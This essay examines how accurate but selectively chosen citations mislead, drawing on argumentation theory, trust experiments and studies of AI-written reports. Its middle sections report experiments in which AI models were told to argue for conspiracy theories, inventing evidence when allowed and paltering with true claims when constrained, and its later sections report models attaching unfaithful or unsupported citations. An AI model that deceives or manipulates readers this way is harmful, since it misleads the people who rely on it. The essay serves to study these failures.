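# Accurate citations that lend unearned authority to weak arguments

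## What an accurate citation does and does not establish

A citation tells a reader where a statement comes from. Readers can look the source up, but even those who don't may give the statement some of the source's authority. An argument whose citations are all accurate can still mislead if its author chose convenient sources, left out their context, or connected them with an inference that none of them supports. The people who have to judge such arguments include editors, journal reviewers, policy staff, and those who oversee AI systems that write reports with footnotes.

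Suppose an adviser at a health ministry writes a memo recommending a daily supplement for everyone over 65, arguing that it prevents falls. The memo cites four trials. All four exist and found fewer falls among the people who took the supplement, and the adviser reports each result correctly. But researchers have run ten comparable trials of this supplement. The memo omits the other six, so someone relying only on the memo does not know they exist.

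A careful reader can put four questions to each citation in the memo:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say this?
3. Does it support the conclusion?
4. Does it represent what is known?

The four trials cited in the memo exist and the adviser describes them accurately, which anyone with library access could confirm in an afternoon. That doesn't settle whether they support the recommendation. Perhaps they enrolled only people with a deficiency that the supplement corrects, in which case they provide little reason to give it to everyone over 65, even though the adviser's sentences ("this trial found fewer falls in the supplement group") would still be true. Accurate citations also don't show whether the four trials represent what is known. If the other six also found fewer falls, the adviser has understated the case. If they found no difference, the memo relies on the favourable part of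 a mixed record.

### Accuracy, support and selection

An accurate citation refers to a real source and reports correctly what that source says. It doesn't establish that the source supports the author's conclusion. Support is the degree to which a source, if correct, gives reason to believe the conclusion it is cited for. Whether the source is correct is a separate question. A trial may be wrong because it was badly run, but even a flawless trial may have little to do with the conclusion. Because support is a matter of degree, it is usually too coarse to say only that a source backs up a conclusion.

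Even a short argument can start from true statements and fail to establish its conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two facts. Reports place a police officer at the scene when an attack began, and later reports announce his death. Neither report establishes the order in which people died, though a reader could easily conclude that he was the first victim. Each report has local truth, meaning that the individual statement is true. Global truth is the truth of the conclusion that someone draws from the statements, and here it is unsettled. The officer may well have been the first victim, and similarly, a failed argument for the supplement would not show that the supplement fails.

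Selective citation means citing the sources that favour a conclusion and leaving out relevant ones that do not, on purpose or not. An adviser whose memo cites four favourable trials may have deliberately left out six unwelcome ones, or may have searched one database, found the four and stopped. Readers usually cannot tell which, and if the other six trials point the other way, they are equally misinformed in both cases.

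Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, is the deliberate version of the wider problem. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) credit the term to earlier work by Schauer and Zeckhauser and distinguish it from two more familiar kinds of deception. Someone who lies by commission states something false, while someone who lies by omission passively lets a mistaken belief stand. A palterer actively says true things in order to mislead. In their example, a recruiter has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, who can do it. While negotiating with her, the recruiter truthfully mentions the hundred-odd applications and the ten strong candidates interviewed, which leads Claire to believe that the recruiter has good alternatives.

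Rogers, a behavioural scientist, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that the palterer "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". A memo alone therefore can't support a charge of paltering. Finding the missing trials can establish selective citation, but establishing paltering also requires evidence of what the adviser knew.

### The unstated step, and three tests of an argument

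The adviser never wrote down the premise that is supposed to connect the four trials to the recommendation. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of premise a warrant. A warrant is supposed to take the reader from the evidence to the conclusion, and it often goes unstated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* discusses an argument from a newspaper report on a man who had organised dog fights. A Humane Society co-ordinator argued for prison because the usual minor penalties would not deter him enough. The argument depends on two unstated premises, that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment should aim at restitution can accept the co-ordinator's stated reason and still reject the conclusion.

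The adviser's memo has at least two warrants of this kind. One is that the people in the trials resemble the people who would get the supplement. The other is that these four trials are a fair sample of the trials that exist. The encyclopedia has an everyday parallel for the second warrant, in which a speaker who has worked with many French men and found them fastidious about their appearance concludes that French men in general are. The speaker's report may be honest, but the generalisation assumes that those colleagues were representative, which nobody has shown. An accurate citation of a trial supports neither of the memo's warrants, because a trial report contains no information about how its readers will later select among trials.

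Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who did much to establish informal logic as a field in the 1970s, proposed three tests of an argument that help show what a citation contributes. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) include them in their taxonomy of argument quality in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, and define them roughly as follows. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. The premises are sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. Hitchcock (2014), writing on Blair's work in *Informal Logic*, lists the matching faults as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion.

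A citation mainly helps establish that a premise is acceptable. It gives the reader grounds to believe, for example, that a certain trial found fewer falls. It may also help the reader judge relevance, if the citing sentence describes who took part and what the researchers measured. It does almost nothing to help the reader judge sufficiency, which depends on all the premises together and, for a claim about what works, on evidence that may not be in the argument.

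Ordinary arguments also seem to be weakest on sufficiency. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 short arguments from online debate portals on a scale from 1 to 3. By majority score, 124 texts got top marks for the relevance of their premises, 51 for acceptability and only 13 for sufficiency. Ratings of overall logical strength also correlated more strongly with sufficiency (0.84) than with acceptability (0.64) or relevance (0.61). Because these were portal posts and the annotators agreed only moderately, the scores are no guide to how often professionally written memos fail. But they fit the suspicion that it is much easier to find one believable, relevant premise than enough of them to support the conclusion.

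The taxonomy also has a stricter standard, global sufficiency, which requires an argument to adequately rebut the counter-arguments its author could anticipate. Only one of the 304 texts got the top score and 231 got the lowest, mostly because few rebutted anything. Annotators agreed less on this standard than on the three tests above. The supplement memo would also score badly, because an adviser who recommends a treatment can anticipate questions about trials in which it did not work, and the memo doesn't address them.

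Appeals to authority show how little an accurate citation settles by itself. The encyclopedia discusses a student essay that argues against stockpiling nuclear weapons because Einstein warned that it would lead to terrible destruction. Even if the quotation is exact, a reader should ask whether Einstein was an authority on this subject, whether the claim rests on evidence, and whether other experts agree. The encyclopedia faults the essay because a great physicist need not be an expert on the politics of weapons, and because military experts disagreed with him. Checking the quotation would not have revealed either problem. Asking whether other experts agree is the traditional logic-textbook way of asking whether a source represents what is known.

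### When selection becomes a fault

Every writer selects evidence, so selection is not a fault in itself. A memo that described all ten trials in full would go unread, and if the ten agree, citing the best four is good editing. Advocates also select openly. A defence lawyer cites the precedents that help the client, and the judge knows the prosecution will cite the others.

Accurate citations mislead when they give a claim more authority than the full evidence would. One way to test for this is to imagine restoring the omitted material. If a sensible reader of all ten trials would be much less confident in the recommendation than a reader of the memo, the four citations gave the memo unearned authority. If their confidence would be about the same, the selection did no harm.

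Open advocacy makes the fault less serious but doesn't always remove it. In 2016 the Democratic candidate running against Senator Richard Burr said in an ad that Burr had "voted no on the Violence Against Women Act". The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Burr had indeed voted against the 2012 version of the law's reauthorisation, a significant vote at the time. It also found that he had voted for a reauthorisation on three other occasions over 13 years, and it rated the ad Half True. Voters know to be wary of campaign ads, but they can't learn about the other three votes from wariness alone. The fault is arguably worse in a ministry memo, because its readers expect advice and have no rival memo to compare it with.

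*Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic model of lying and misleading, points out that perjury can depend on literal falsehood without proof that the statement deceived anyone, while protection laws recognise that a statement with nothing false in it can mislead by omission or selective emphasis. A reviewer who checks only whether the footnotes are correct is applying something like the perjury standard, when the document's readers need the standard used in protection laws.

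*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) treats a scientific paper as a defeasible argument, meaning one that later evidence can overturn, and proposes a format for recording such arguments so that computers can process them. The smallest record holds a statement and its attribution, and the fullest adds all the relevant evidence and challenges, for and against. The memo's footnotes provide only a statement and its attribution, so readers are mistaken when they treat them as a full record of the evidence.

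### Citations written by AI, and the order of the checks

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and many can now cite sources. A deep research system uses a language model to search many sources on a question and write a report with citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers, in which the most common design retrieves documents first and writes from them. Some designs instead write the answer first and then look for sources to attach, so they can easily select only sources that support what they have already written.

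Research on these systems uses some of the same words differently. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to produce it. A model might produce "the capital of Germany is Berlin" from its training and then attach a retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees nothing wrong. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) follows this usage. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" for a different problem, citations that fail to support the claims they accompany.

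An accurate citation, as defined above, need not be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, which requires that the model relied on the cited document. That reliance matters to someone studying the model, but someone judging the supplement memo needs to know what the trial report says and how much weight it deserves. Much of this research also uses "support" to mean that a document backs the sentence beside the footnote. Whether the document supports the argument's conclusion is a harder question.

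Tests of AI systems have concentrated on fabrication, which is the easier problem. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading output into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, where technically true statements mislead through framing or selective emphasis. Real citations used out of context fall under distortion. Of the 50 benchmarks the paper reviews, all test for fabrication and nine test for omission. Three touch on distortion, but none makes it the main focus. A system could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks and still use real citations out of context.

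Whether a person or a machine wrote the memo, it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. Discovering an invented source can take a minute and end the review, and there is little point in searching for missing trials before knowing what the cited ones found.

1. Find each source and confirm that it exists.
2. Read the passage behind each citing sentence, with enough of its surroundings to notice a dropped qualification.
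3. Write out the conclusion and the warrant that leads to it, then ask what backs the warrant.
4. Search for comparable evidence that the author did not cite. For the memo, this is where the other six trials turn up.
5. Decide how far to believe the conclusion, allowing for how the evidence came to be chosen. With the memo, a short calculation can do part of this work.

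## Why accurate citations persuade more than they should

An official who opens the supplement memo will form a view of it long before anyone looks up a trial. Part of that view comes from seeing footnotes at all, and part from reading four favourable results in a row. Psychologists have tested these two influences in separate experiments. Researchers who study social media also consider how many people an argument reaches, which can matter more than how strongly it persuades each of them. Authority, one-sidedness and reach are worth separating because a precaution against one can be useless against another. For example, a reader who checks the memo's footnotes will find nothing wrong, because the citations are accurate.

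### Citations as a sign of authority

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT answered, the researchers cut each answer to at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Each citation was a bracketed numeral that showed its web address only when the reader held the mouse over it. For some participants, these addresses were the top results of a Google search on the answer's text. For others, they came from searches on other people's questions, so they usually had nothing to do with the answer.

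Answers without citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, answers with one got 8.10 and answers with five got 8.17. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. ChatGPT had written each answer before the search for sources began, so the citations did not affect the quality of the answers, yet adding one raised trust by about 0.4 points.

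Participants rarely checked the citations they were trusting. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that carried a citation, just under 10%, and to count as checking, they only had to hold the mouse over a citation numeral, not open the page. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101 did, compared with 24 of 96 who saw a single citation), though they also had five times as many numerals to hover over. Answers that people checked got lower ratings, perhaps because checking exposed problems, but Ding and colleagues prefer the explanation that doubtful readers check more.

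Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones after adjustment for demographics, but still about 0.13 points higher than those with no citations. The gap between random and valid citations is a little puzzling, because readers who never used the mouse saw the same numeral either way. If readers checked random links about as often as valid ones, the checked answers would have had to score nearly three points lower than the rest to produce this gap, but checked answers with random links averaged 7.55. Some of the gap may be chance. The analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent although each person supplied about ten, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. The same problem affects the main result, so its direction deserves more confidence than its size.

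Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. A citation lets readers monitor the writer by checking the source. If readers don't check because they know they could, the writer gets the same credit as if someone had checked.

The kind of source and the reader's attitude to it also matter. In *Misplaced trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four experiments in the United States, each with between 382 and 605 participants. In the first two, everyone read an article about a fictional "Valza virus", which claimed that a government laboratory had created the virus as a bioweapon. One version quoted university scientists describing their own studies, and the other quoted activists. The later experiments used articles claiming that genetically modified food causes tumours, and the scientific version referred to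 a real study of mice that had since been retracted.

Across the four experiments, scientific references raised belief in these false claims by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the first three, which also measured trust in science, references raised belief by 0.50 standard deviations among participants with high trust and by 0.06 among those with low trust, which is indistinguishable from zero.

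Warren (2021), in *People who trust science are less likely to fall for misinformation*, stresses that people with high trust in science believed the false articles less overall, so the results don't show that trusting science makes people gullible. In the first experiment, when the articles had no scientific references, people with high trust rated their belief at an average of 2.90 on a five-point scale, and people with low trust at 3.90. With references, the averages were 3.77 and 3.82, so the references removed almost all the protection that trust in science had given.

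Understanding how research works also protected people unevenly. In the third experiment, participants with a better grasp of scientific method believed the articles less overall, but references raised their belief more than other people's. O'Brien and colleagues traced this to one version of the article, which described the retracted mouse experiment in detail. Training in methods teaches people to look for published, peer-reviewed experiments, and the article didn't mention the retraction. The pattern is only suggestive, because nobody had predicted it and it did not appear in the other experiments. That version of the article is also the closest these experiments come to a real source that misleads through missing context.

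The fourth experiment tested a remedy. Before reading about modified food, some participants listed three occasions on which people needed to think for themselves and not blindly trust what they were told. Others listed ways science had benefited humanity, and a control group listed interesting landscapes. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, belief averaged 3.23 after the critical-thinking exercise and 3.54 in the control group. The exercise lowered belief whether or not the article had scientific references. But every article in the experiment was false, so the exercise may have made people doubt whatever they read next, which wouldn't help a reviewer tell good memos from bad ones.

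Neither set of experiments tests how readers respond to selectively assembled evidence, such as four accurately reported trials when six others are missing. Ding and colleagues varied whether an answer had links and whether the links were relevant, but never compared a fair set of sources with one chosen to favor the answer. O'Brien and colleagues changed several things at once, including the speakers' credentials and the description of their research, so the effect can't be attributed to references alone. Together, the experiments make it likely that citations lend a claim some credibility before anyone examines them.

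### Shortcuts, and what they leave unexplained

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the presence of scientists in an article may signal expertise to readers. Few readers know enough about virology to judge a claim on its merits, so they go by who is making it. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a well-known account of this in the 1980s. They proposed that people weigh a message's arguments when they are willing and able to think hard about it, and otherwise rely on simpler features, such as the speaker's standing or the number of arguments. On this account, a busy official might find a memo with twenty footnotes more convincing than one with four, without considering what any of the footnotes adds.

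That is plausible, but the experiments support it only in part. If readers were counting citations, five should have had more effect than one in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and they didn't. Perhaps a single numeral is enough to signal that a source exists. Or perhaps the shortcut applies to arguments in the text, and readers don't treat extra footnotes on the same three sentences as extra arguments. Ding and colleagues also asked about short answers to questions that participants had made up on the spot, which differ considerably from a recommendation for everyone over 65. Neither team measured how hard people were thinking, so the shortcut remains an interpretation of their results.

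Careful reading may not be the cure that this account suggests. The retracted mouse study seems to have impressed the readers best equipped to evaluate an experiment. Careful readers can weigh only what is in front of them, so if a writer has chosen true facts that point one way, close attention to those facts may strengthen the false impression.

### True facts that point one way

Rogers and colleagues tested paltering in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played a landowner and met a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether the buyer had commercial plans for this site. The buyer always had such plans. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some replied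 with the true statement, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

Of the sellers who heard the truth, 92% afterwards believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% after the palter and 3% after the lie. These beliefs affected the lowest offer that sellers would accept, which averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The palter and the lie did not differ significantly on either measure, so in this setting a true statement misled people about as well as a false one.

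The misled sellers trusted the buyer about as much as the other sellers did, and were about as willing to negotiate with the same person again. Trust fell sharply only after the researchers revealed the buyer's plans. A reader's feeling that a writer has been straightforward is therefore weak evidence that the writer has been.

One of the authors, Francesca Gino, later came under scrutiny over data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors state that she had no part in collecting the data for the negotiation experiment, and the fourth says he doesn't know. The experiment was also small, it involved one evasive answer and no citations, and the sellers couldn't look anything up. A palter in conversation may work differently from a page of accurate findings that a reader could verify.

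### An AI restricted to accurate claims

A much larger set of experiments more closely matches the situation in the memo. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to have a text conversation with an AI system, which argued either for or against the theory. They then rated the theory again. The median conversation lasted five to six minutes in the first three experiments.

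Those three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. In the first, a version with almost all its safeguards removed was allowed to invent evidence. In the second, the standard version was also allowed to do so. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to persuade but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". They then had other AI models extract the factual claims, check them against the web and score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Claims that scored below 40 were counted as false.

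| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to invent | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was allowed to make things up, it was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. Telling it to be accurate cut its effect in favour of the theories by almost two thirds and left its effect against them about the same. But it still increased belief by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6). In fact-checking, 91% of the participants' theories were rated false, so the model was mostly using accurate claims to move people towards something untrue.

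The average of 4.6 combines two different kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of cases, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the researchers read 60 of these conversations, they found that the model had often started to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, the model argued for the theory and raised belief by between seven and eight points, which was 64% of the standard version's effect when it was free to invent.

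By this arithmetic, refusals explain roughly three of the seven points lost between the second and third experiments, and weaker persuasion explains about four. Costello and colleagues attribute more of the loss to refusals in their discussion, but both clearly mattered. For someone judging a finished memo, the result among compliant conversations is more relevant, because an adviser who gave up on finding the facts unhelpful would never have sent a memo.

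Costello and colleagues think the model used accurate claims to raise belief in false theories by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could no longer fabricate evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The researchers suggest that the local truth of an argument's claims may correspond only weakly to the global truth of its conclusion. In line with this view, they found that in the second experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average for all of them. But a conversation with high average accuracy could still contain one decisive invention. In the third experiment, where inventions were rarer, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 5.1 points.

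The participants do not seem to have noticed that they were hearing only one side. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 on a five-point scale) than people who heard the case against it did (3.84). They also reported learning more new information. Both groups rated the AI as about equally unbiased, and the second experiment produced the same pattern. The model could lie in both experiments, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of accurate claims. But they do suggest that a reader's impression of having heard a strong and balanced case is weak evidence that the case was either.

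Corrections helped when the model had been lying. After the second experiment, participants had another AI conversation that rebutted the false claims they had heard, and their belief fell by 15.4 points, to below where it had started. Paltering gives a fact-checker less to rebut because the claims are accurate but misleading. The fact-checker has to find out what context is missing and then supply it.

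The third experiment is weaker evidence than the first two. The researchers did not register it separately in advance and treat all its results as exploratory. It used only one model, which is now well behind the best available. Its participants were recruited separately and were on average 48 years old, compared with 59 in the second experiment, although age didn't reliably predict how much people's views changed. The paltering explanation is inferred from the effect that remained once most of the false claims were gone. Some claims were still false, and no group heard the same facts with their context restored, which would have tested the explanation directly. Participants also heard the claims in a chat, not in arguments with footnotes, so nobody has yet measured what citations would have added.

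### How far readers follow the strength of an argument

Costello and colleagues themselves make a respectable case that this worry is overdone. They argue that people are not especially gullible, despite the common assumption, and are moved more by strong arguments than by weak ones, which may be part of why mass persuasion is so difficult. True conclusions also generally have more and better evidence behind them, so if everyone has to argue with accurate facts, the side that is right should usually win.

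The third experiment partly supports this. When limited to accurate claims, the model was more than twice as effective against conspiracy theories as for them. Some of that advantage came from the refusals. The researchers therefore compared conversations in which the model argued for the theory with matched ones in which it argued against the theory but would have been willing to argue for it. Arguing against still had the larger effect, by 3.1 points, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain the drop, since conversations averaged about 12 substantive, checkable claims in both the second and third experiments. That average covers both sides of the argument, so the number could have changed on one side, but it suggests that the quality of the claims mattered as well as their number.

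Truth also had an advantage in the first experiment, when the model was free to lie. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. In a fourth experiment, with four newer models, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by fewer than nine points with any of the models. Nobody posted anything, but people seem to be more careful about what they will repeat than about what they privately come to believe.

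The fourth experiment also showed that limits on dishonesty can come from the model itself rather than the user's instructions. All four models had permission to invent evidence, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did as instructed and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Someone who wants to mislead can choose a compliant model and is unlikely to ask for accuracy, so these safeguards depend largely on the developer. Training can also weaken them by rewarding arguments that people find convincing, whether or not they are sound.

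Readers respond to an argument's strength as it appears on the page, and many don't allow enough for evidence that the writer withheld. In the supplement memo, four favourable trials are a strong argument if they are the only four. Conspiracy theories are probably a hard test for a truthful advocate, because most are false and accurate evidence for them is scarce. A health ministry deciding about a supplement faces a mixed record, in which an advocate for either side can find several sound and relevant studies. The truth constraint might well give less protection there than it did in the experiment, but Costello and colleagues didn't test such questions.

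### Reach

The experiments so far concern individual readers. A misleading argument's total effect also depends on how many people see it, and content that is not plainly false can reach far more people. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how links on Facebook affected Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021. It defined a link's impact as a combination of how persuasive it was and how many people saw it.

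To measure persuasion, researchers showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and recorded how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on features such as plausibility. The researchers used these results and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links widely circulated on Facebook, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. The best predictor of harm was how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, this held whether or not the headline was true.

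Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that encouraged scepticism about the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, because users saw them far more often. Flagged links reduced intentions more per view, so the result does not show that misleading truths persuade better than lies.

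A rough calculation shows why the flagged links had so little effect. They received 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users, or about one view for every 27 users. In the experiments, headlines with false claims lowered intentions by around 1.5 percentage points. Averaged over all users, that is about 0.06 points each, close to the published estimate. Even if the flagged links had been twice as persuasive, the unflagged ones would still have had more than 20 times the effect.

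The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and went on to mention a federal investigation. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The event was real, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out, most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives another example of missing context. A popular story before the 2020 election reported that military ballots, most of them for Donald Trump, had been found in the rubbish. The headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

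The 46-fold figure is easy to overstate. "Unflagged" means only that fact-checkers had not marked a link as false, so the category may include falsehoods they missed. The estimates for most links are predictions from the 130 headlines tested. They concern intentions, and Allen calls the suggestion that about three million more people might otherwise have been vaccinated a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". The analysis covers only links, so it leaves out claims spread in photos, videos or plain text. It also can't show whether flagged links had few viewers because they were already obscure or because flagging reduced their reach.

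The researchers studied headlines rather than footnoted arguments, and they did not examine how a selective memo spreads. Their approach is still a sensible way for an editor or a ministry to decide where to focus effort. A one-sided briefing that only three officials will read can do limited damage, but the same four trials in a press release or a clinical guideline could mislead many people, even if each is only slightly persuaded. The wider the intended audience, the stronger the case for looking for the missing trials before publication, even if every footnote has passed a check.

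## Checking each source, and the step from the sources to the conclusion

A reviewer who has confirmed that a source exists still has to compare the citing sentence with the passage it relies on, then work out how the author got from that passage to the conclusion. The comparison is tedious but fairly mechanical, and software can do part of it. Judging the inference is harder for both people and language models because the weak step is usually unstated.

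### Comparing a sentence with its source

It helps to first split the text into single claims, since one sentence can make several and its footnote may cover only one. Suppose an early draft of the supplement memo said "Daily supplements prevent falls and fractures in older people" and cited one trial. The sentence makes one claim about falls and another about fractures. The reviewer looks in the trial report for support for each and finds this passage: "Care-home residents with a deficiency who took the supplement had slightly fewer falls. The result may not hold in other settings. We did not record fractures." The reviewer can compare the two texts on four points.

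| | Draft memo | Trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "prevent" | "slightly fewer" |
| Population | Older people | Care-home residents with a deficiency |
| Outcome | Falls and fractures | Falls only |
| Hedges | None | May not hold in other settings |

The draft goes beyond the trial on all four points. It would be accurate to write that in one trial, care-home residents with a deficiency had slightly fewer falls when they took the supplement. That claim is much less useful to someone who wants to recommend the supplement to everyone over 65, which may be why the draft overstated the result.

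*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* (Ngatuvai, Autrey and colleagues, 2021) describes some common forms of the problem. The cited article may not contain the fact, may reach the opposite conclusion, or may report the finding for a population too different from the one in the new article. The paper also mentions a survey in which only 4% of published scientists regularly checked the citations in articles they read.

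*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives the latest estimate of how often medical papers misreport their sources. It combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. A "quotation" here is any statement credited to a source, with or without quotation marks. It found that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% were seriously wrong. In one serious error, a paper said that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the sources it cited never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

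The same two researchers published a higher estimate of 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), but the drop since then reflects a change of method. Many of the underlying studies divided errors by the number of references, which makes the rate look too high because authors often quote a reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted the older set of studies for this, they got 17.0%. They found no improvement since the 1980s, and only slightly fewer errors in more prestigious journals. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%.

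Even the 8% figure matters in a document with many footnotes. If each of 20 citations independently had an 8% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 81%. Errors probably cluster in the work of careless authors, so the true chance for a typical document is lower. Baethge and Jergas recommend spot checks, which are sensible but easy to overrate. If two of the 20 citations are seriously wrong and an editor checks five at random, the editor will miss both about 55% of the time. It is better to check all the citations that the conclusion depends on most.

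### What automated checks measure

*SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a program that compares a citing sentence with the full text of its source. The program first strips the sentence to its claim. For example, a sentence saying that Smith and colleagues found a 30% drop in cardiovascular risk from exercise becomes "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". It then splits the source into overlapping passages of 512 characters and retrieves 15 that are close to the claim in meaning and 15 that share its keywords. A language model reads the best three and labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. The program shows the user those three passages and the model's reasoning.

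The "partially supported" label applies to many of the problems in the draft memo. Haan's example is the claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in heart disease risk when, according to the source, it reduced risk by up to 50% in some studies and results vary. An editor would want to reword that sentence rather than delete it.

The program removes the mention of who found a result, which turns a report of one study's result into a general claim. A citation can report the study accurately without supporting that claim. The program also gives the model only three 512-character pieces of the paper, or roughly 250 words, which may leave out a caveat that appears elsewhere in the paper. When the full text is behind a paywall, the program uses the abstract instead, where caveats are even less common.

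In a test on 112 citations, the best of Haan's fine-tuned models chose the right label about 66% of the time. Haan also reports a score of about 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses but penalises a model more for calling a supported claim "uncertain" than for calling an unsupported claim "supported". Most editors would surely consider the second mistake worse. The "right" labels came from GPT-4.1, another language model, so the test measures agreement with that model and not with human experts. For now, the program is probably most useful for quickly finding the relevant passage for a person to read.

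In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models with web search write research reports with citations. They scored each citation separately on whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the sentence's facts. A language model judged topic and facts, after the researchers had reviewed between 50 and 100 of its judgements by hand. These are five of the 14 results.

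| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Someone who clicks on a few of these links will usually land on a real page about the right subject and may reasonably feel reassured, but the factual claims are much less reliable. Separate scores reveal the factual errors, which working links would mask in a single average.

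The factual scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The judge marked a citation as failed if the page contradicted the sentence, if the fact was missing, or if the judge was unsure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that had no citation of its own, so a sentence of the model's own commentary could count as a failed citation. Readers can also be unsure which sentences a footnote covers, which is why Baethge and Jergas advise authors to put references right beside the claim.

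The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Their scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, which may be right, but a model limited to two calls may also write fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to get right. GPT-5.4's score was also fairly flat between 50 and 100 calls before it halved at 150, so the last figure may be partly noise.

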